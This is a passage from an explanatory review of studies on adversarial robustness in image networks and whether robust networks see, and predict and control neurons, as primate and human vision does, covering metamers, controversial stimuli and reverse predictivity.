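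Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower their main figure. Under the transfer attack, the network already scores below the best adversarially trained network, which reaches 73.71%. If the result holds up, it is still impressive for a network trained without adversarial images.

The robustness also depends on each oscillator turning in only two dimensions. When the researchers allowed four, ordinary accuracy rose to 92.06% but accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%. They suggest that units with only two dimensions are too tightly coupled to follow an attack individually. The two-dimensional version may also hide its gradients better, but accuracy was still 81.81% under the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and this counts against simple gradient masking.

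### Are more human-like models more secure?

Each of these projects added one biological feature to a network. Hoak and colleagues instead asked whether existing networks that resemble primate vision are harder to fool. For the published version of their study, they took 144 networks from Brain-Score, a public platform that compares networks with neural recordings and human behaviour. It also includes engineering tests, such as accuracy on corrupted images. They attacked every network with AutoAttack at three small budgets and calculated how much of the variation in robust accuracy each type of score explained:

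| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to neural recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Match to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At the largest budget, none of these relationships was statistically significant. A network's average similarity to the brain is therefore almost useless for predicting whether it will resist even a fairly weak attack.

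Some individual tests were more informative. More robust networks tended to predict V1 and V2 responses to textures better, which fits the correlation that led to VOneNet. They were also more likely to choose shape over texture when the two conflicted. Networks that could recognise objects without their overall structure tended to be less robust. In the first version of the study, with 118 networks, Hoak and colleagues found that many measures of human-like behaviour correlated with lower robustness at the two larger budgets.

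These patterns need confirmation. With 105 tests and three budgets, about 16 correlations would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The networks also differed in design, size and training data, any of which could affect both scores. The survey is stronger evidence against a general rule that human-like networks are secure than for any particular way of making networks robust.

### A model built from a fly's wiring

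A more complete model of a visual system exists for the fruit fly, because anatomists have mapped its neural connections. The model, flyvis, has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, connected according to this map. Its developers trained the remaining settings, such as the strength of each type of connection, so the model could estimate motion in film clips.

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, attacked flyvis and three sizes of convolutional network trained on the same task. Each model watched a striped grating move in one direction. PGD then searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the model report a direction more than 90 degrees off. The table gives the median size of these perturbations as a fraction of the grating's contrast:

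| Model | Parameters | Grating contrast 0.5 | Grating contrast 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| flyvis | 8,161 | 0.274 | 0.231 |
| Small network | 8,161 | 0.137 | 0.126 |
| Medium network | 50,002 | 0.194 | 0.212 |
| Large network | 988,418 | 0.194 | 0.212 |

The fly model, flyvis, withstood about twice as large a perturbation as a convolutional network with the same number of parameters. Larger networks closed most of this gap without any biological wiring, and at still lower contrasts the largest ones did slightly better than flyvis. Even the gap with the small network may have causes other than the wiring, since flyvis also has recurrent connections and its developers trained it differently.

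All of these perturbations are large. At a contrast of 0.5, reversing flyvis's answer takes a change of about 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 35/255. Random noise of the same size as the successful perturbations never reversed a model's answer in 660 trials. But a plain grating moving the opposite way reversed the answers of flyvis and the two larger networks at roughly twice the size of the optimised perturbation. Dhawan suggests that the attack also works by adding motion in the opposite direction. If so, the attack partly changes what the film shows, and the convolutional networks may be hard to fool here simply because judging the direction of a grating is much easier than recognising objects.

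## Whether robust networks see as primates do

Adversarial training is not based on biology, but it may still make networks more like primates. Image changes computed on robust networks alter people's answers and shift the activity of IT sites, while changes of the same size computed on a standard network barely affect people. This may be because robust networks and primates recognise objects by the same features. But as Reznik and colleagues point out, image changes computed on one system can affect another even if the two have only some features in common.

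A network can differ from a person by reacting to changes that people ignore, as a standard network does with the altered panda. It can also fail to react to changes that people notice, as the robust digit classifiers did when they gave the same answer after a digit had turned into another one. Adversarial training directly addresses only the first problem, so researchers have to test for the second separately.

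### Images that match inside a network

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response at some stage of a sensory system. For example, a screen's mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light because both excite each type of colour receptor in the eye by the same amount.

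Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks instead of people. They started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until one layer of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a photograph. Ilyas and colleagues had used a similar calculation to build their training images, but started from an unrelated photograph. Each layer in these networks depends only on the layers before it, so two images that match at one layer also match at every later one, and the network gives them the same label. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise the metamer of a dog as a dog.

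In each experiment, about 20 people assigned images to one of 16 categories. Metamers from early layers looked like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Metamers from the late layers of ten standard networks often looked like noise, and accuracy fell nearly to chance. Three of these networks were among the top four on a public ranking of how well networks predict neural responses. Neither training without labels nor training on restyled images, which makes networks rely less on texture, solved the problem.

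Every version of adversarial training that Feather and colleagues tried made metamers easier to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size did not, so the benefit came from choosing the changes adversarially. Metamers from the late layers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs.

Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between a network's robustness and how well people recognised its metamers was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two other versions of AlexNet were equally robust, one with a V1 stage like VOneNet's and one that smoothed its internal signals before reducing their resolution. But people recognised the metamers of the smoothing network much better.

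Feather and colleagues found a likely reason when they showed each network's metamers to other networks. People and other networks tended to fail to recognize the same metamers. Each standard network therefore seems to be insensitive to some differences that affect both people and other networks. Adversarial training removes some of these insensitivities, which makes a network more like other networks as well as more like a person.

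People might have similar peculiarities, but nobody can check directly because nobody can compute metamers for an individual brain. Feather and colleagues think this unlikely to explain the gap, because changes in training and design considerably reduced the networks' peculiarities. This shows only that a recognition system can work without many of them, and human vision may still have them.

A network can also pass the metamer test without resembling a brain. One that copied its input would pass perfectly, because a photograph's only metamer would be the photograph itself. Other tests are needed to show whether a network represents images as the brain does. The usual one measures how well the network predicts neural responses, but it may not be strict enough. Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well networks predicted responses in any area of the ventral stream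 and how well people recognised the networks' metamers.

### Controlling neurons in steps

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 as models of IT. They recorded from face-selective parts of IT in two macaques and fitted encoding models to the responses to 800 photographs. On new photographs, the two networks' predictions were almost equally accurate at many recording sites.

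The researchers then used each network to control the five most reliable sites in each monkey. For every site they took ten photographs and made 11 versions of each, which the network predicted would move the response in steps from low to high. They showed these images the next day and calculated the correlation between the intended and recorded responses:

| Monkey | Images from robust network | Images from standard network |
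|---|---|---|
| First | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.71 | 0.31 |

A correlation of 0.86 means the intended steps accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the responses, compared with less than a quarter for 0.47. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.

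The images also differed visibly. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, an abstract by Prince and colleagues (2025), reports that the robust network strengthened whole contours, such as the curves of a face, while the standard network mostly changed textures such as fur.

The result came from only ten sites in face-selective cortex and one pair of networks, but it has held up in larger experiments. Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) reports tests of ten networks on neurons in V3, V4 and the front part of IT in five macaques. Most of the networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but robust versions of a ResNet and a vision transformer controlled the neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. Reznik and colleagues cite an August 2026 paper by Prince and colleagues that also found stronger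 control with robust networks.

*Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026) reports a parallel result in hearing. The study synthesised sounds for which a standard and a robust network made different predictions about the human auditory cortex. The robust network predicted brain scans much better in every region tested, a difference that did not appear with natural sounds.

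Robust networks sometimes have an advantage on ordinary images too, as Kong and colleagues found when they used them to predict responses in macaque V1. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, adversarial robustness was the only measure tested that predicted how well networks matched neural responses to naturalistic images. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images did not reliably predict this match, so a network can become better at recognising drawings or foggy photographs without becoming a better model of visual cortex.

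### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how two models can predict a neuron's response equally well but differ greatly in how well they control it. The paper treats the predicted response as a weighted sum of image features. The most efficient way to raise it is to change each feature in proportion to its weight. If a feature hardly varies between photographs, an error in its weight has little effect on predictions for photographs and can go unnoticed. But when the model is used to control the neuron, the same error can change the image in the wrong direction.

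Suppose a neuron responds to one coarse feature with a true weight of 1 and ignores one fine feature. Across photographs, the coarse feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the fine one of 0.01. If the two vary independently, the typical error in a fitted weight is about

noise in the response / (√(number of photographs) × standard deviation of the feature)

With 800 photographs and noise of 1, the typical error in the fitted weight is 0.035 for the coarse feature and 3.5 for the fine one. Suppose the fitted weights are 1 and 3.5, and only the fine weight is wrong. On a typical photograph, this error changes the prediction by just 3.5 × 0.01, or 0.035.

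Now change the features by a total distance of 1 in the direction of the fitted weights. Nearly all of the change goes into the fine feature:

| Weights used to change the image | Change in coarse feature | Change in fine feature | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1 and 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted (1 and 3.5) | 0.27 | 0.96 | 3.64 | 0.27 |

The faulty model predicts a rise more than 13 times as large as the actual rise. But for the image made with the correct weights, in which only the coarse feature has changed, it correctly predicts a rise of 1.

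This matches Wang and colleagues' description of the experiments. Models that controlled neurons poorly tended to change fine detail, which varies little in natural images, and the neurons responded weakly to those changes. Some of these models could still predict which images made by other networks would control the neurons.

The theory is much simpler than the encoding models used in practice, which have thousands of features. Researchers usually fit these models with ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so limits this kind of error. The theory alone also does not explain why robust networks are better controllers. A likely reason is that they rely less on fine detail, as Kong and colleagues found by comparing the stripes that the networks' units preferred. Image changes computed on a robust network would then use less of their budget on details that neurons ignore.

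### Directions in human brain scans

Nikolas McNeal and N. Apurva Ratan Murty examined encoding models of the human brain in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*. They fitted models of the areas that respond most to faces, bodies or places, using scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 images three times. The models used 14 existing networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50.

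For each network, the researchers calculated which image changes would most affect the predicted responses of 50 small blocks of brain tissue. The most effective changes for different standard networks were nearly at right angles, although the networks predicted the scans about equally well. At most one of any two such networks can correctly predict which change affects the brain most. The most effective changes were more similar across robust networks, but these were all ResNet-50s trained in the same way with different perturbation budgets, so the similarity may partly reflect their common design.

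McNeal and Ratan Murty then chose a fixed change in the predicted response and let the image change by as much as necessary to produce it. Standard networks needed only tiny changes with no visible meaning. Robust networks needed larger ones, which people could interpret:

- For the face area, the changes made parts of the image look more or less like a face.
- For the body area, they emphasised or removed body parts.
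- For the place area, raising the response turned people into parts of the background, and lowering it blurred or erased parts of the scene.

These changes fit what neuroscientists know about the three areas, but they are weaker evidence than the recordings from monkeys because McNeal and Ratan Murty did not show the images to anyone in a scanner. The model also learns during fitting that the face area responds to faces, and researchers already get recognisable changes when they use robust networks to raise an object category's score. Together, these two effects could make an image more face-like even if the brain area and the network used different features of faces.

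### Images on which robust networks disagree

In 2020, Tal Golan and colleagues introduced a stricter test based on controversial stimuli, images synthesised so that two networks confidently give different answers and a person can agree with at most one of them. The team made these images by adjusting pixels, using networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. When they paired a standard network with a robust one, people tended to agree with the robust one. This is good evidence that adversarial training brings a network's answers closer to people's.

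When both networks were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the images. This difference from human vision reveals little about where the networks place the boundary between frogs and lions, because they never learned to reject images that show no object.

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues published a version of the test with images that contain object-like forms. They used four robust ImageNet networks and eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. BigGAN, a program that generates pictures, made each image from 130 numbers. Two of them set the mixture of two categories and the rest set other aspects of its appearance. An evolutionary search adjusted these numbers to minimise

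−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

where p₁(A) is the probability that one network gives to category A, and p₂(B) is the probability that the other gives to category B. The sum is small only if both networks are confident. The search needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot interfere with it.

Reznik and colleagues tested all six pairs of four networks, with all 56 ways of assigning different categories to the two networks in a pair. They ran at least eight searches for each combination and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people each judged 168 images, without a time limit, by choosing between the two categories and rating their confidence, so each image received ten judgments.

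| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A network and a person, on images made with that network | 48.6–51.3% |
| A network and a person, on images made with two of the other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| One of 17 further robust networks and a person | 67.3% on average |
| Two people | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other people and a person, on images made with a given network | 85.0–86.8% |

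Even when all ten people chose the same category for an image, the four networks agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time, so ambiguous images cannot explain the low scores in the first row.

### How selecting for disagreement affects the scores

The two networks used to make an image always choose opposite categories, so a person agrees with exactly one of them. The average agreement across the four networks must therefore be about 50%, however human-like they are. Their scores, 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, average exactly 50%.

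The networks' individual scores could differ. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed the preferences of one of the four networks, that network agreed with them on 85.5% to 87.9% of judgements. Agreement with the others would have had to fall to compensate. The finding therefore means that none of the four networks is clearly closer to people than the others when the networks disagree. It does not mean that robust networks match people no better than chance on images in general.

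If two networks each agree with people on 95% of ordinary images with two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree with each other on 9.5% of those images (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If an experimenter shows people only the images on which the networks disagree, each network will match people half the time. Two networks that each agreed with people on just 60% of ordinary images would also score 50% on the images where they disagreed.

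The 1,008 images show that robust networks make confident errors on pictures that people classify consistently. Adversarial training doesn't rule out such errors, because the search could move far from the training photographs.

The 17 further networks were not used to make the images, so the method does not force their agreement to be 50%. Their average of 67.3% may be lower than it would be on ordinary pictures, because the search selected images that mislead at least one robust network. Networks with similar training may share some weaknesses. The search did not select images to make people disagree, although individual people may also have adversarial weaknesses, as Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015.

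The 14-point gap between 67.3% and 81.3% was therefore measured on images chosen against robust networks. It still shows that these networks would be unusual among the 60 people, even when the search had not targeted them. Two networks agreed on 67.2% of the images, so they were no closer to each other than to people.

If adversarial training pushed all networks towards the way primates see, more robust networks should give answers more similar to one another. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found no such convergence across several architectures and datasets. Among the 17 networks Reznik and colleagues tested, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree more with people. Feather and colleagues had found much the same with metamers. Adversarial training seems to bring some benefit, but one that does not keep growing with robustness.

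Reznik and colleagues did not include standard networks, so their experiment cannot show whether adversarial training made the networks more human-like. The earlier results with digits and CIFAR-10 suggest that it did.

A different training objective might help more. Golan and colleagues also tested generative classifiers, which learn what images of each category look like and choose the category that best explains a new image. On digits and CIFAR-10, these predicted people's answers better than ordinary classifiers did. Generative classifiers learn something about the whole range of images in a category, whereas adversarial training mainly affects how a network responds to images close to its training photographs. Nobody has yet established whether the advantage holds for controversial images with ImageNet's categories.

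### Predicting a network from the brain

Encoding models can also hide features that a network has and the brain lacks. Suppose a network represents ten unrelated features and IT represents only five of them. An encoding model can still predict every IT neuron perfectly from the network by giving the other five features a weight of zero. But IT activity cannot be used to predict the network units that represent the features IT lacks.

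Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore reversed the usual test and predicted each network unit with a weighted sum of the responses at sites in macaque IT. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), a later study that uses the same approach, gives the score as

variance explained = ( c / √(q₁q₂) )²

where c is the correlation between predicted and actual responses on images not used for fitting. The reliabilities q₁ and q₂ measure how consistent each set of responses is across repeated measurements. A correlation of 0.6 with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.36/0.72, or 50%. Averaging over all units gives the network's reverse predictivity.

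The data came from 288 IT sites in two macaques. According to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026), the monkeys performed 45 tasks that required telling two objects apart, using 1,320 images of ten objects. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. Eighty people did the same tasks.

Good networks explained about half of the variance in IT responses, but IT activity could not predict many of the networks' units. Muzellec and Kar then used each monkey's sites to predict the other's, and this worked about equally well in both directions, so the regression method does not always favour one direction.

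This control does not fully solve the sampling problem, because IT contains millions of neurons and a few hundred sites may miss some of the features they represent. A network unit that matches one of the missing features will seem to have no counterpart in IT. The two monkeys' recordings could miss the same features and still predict each other equally well. Recordings from more sites would show how many of the unexplained units truly have no counterpart in IT.

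Muzellec and Kar nonetheless found that the units IT predicted well, which they call "common" units, were better than the "unique" units at predicting the choices of people and monkeys. Sampling alone would not easily explain this difference. Exame reports that increasing a network's capacity or training it for a single task lowered reverse predictivity, even though these changes can improve predictions of neurons. Muzellec and Kar also list adversarial robustness among the factors that influence reverse predictivity.

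Unique units might help explain why some networks control neurons poorly. An encoding model can give weight to a unit with no counterpart in IT if the unit's output happens to correlate with a neuron's response to photographs. An image change that drives this unit may then have no effect on the neuron. Researchers could test this by checking whether image changes computed from a network's common units alone control IT better than changes computed from all its units.
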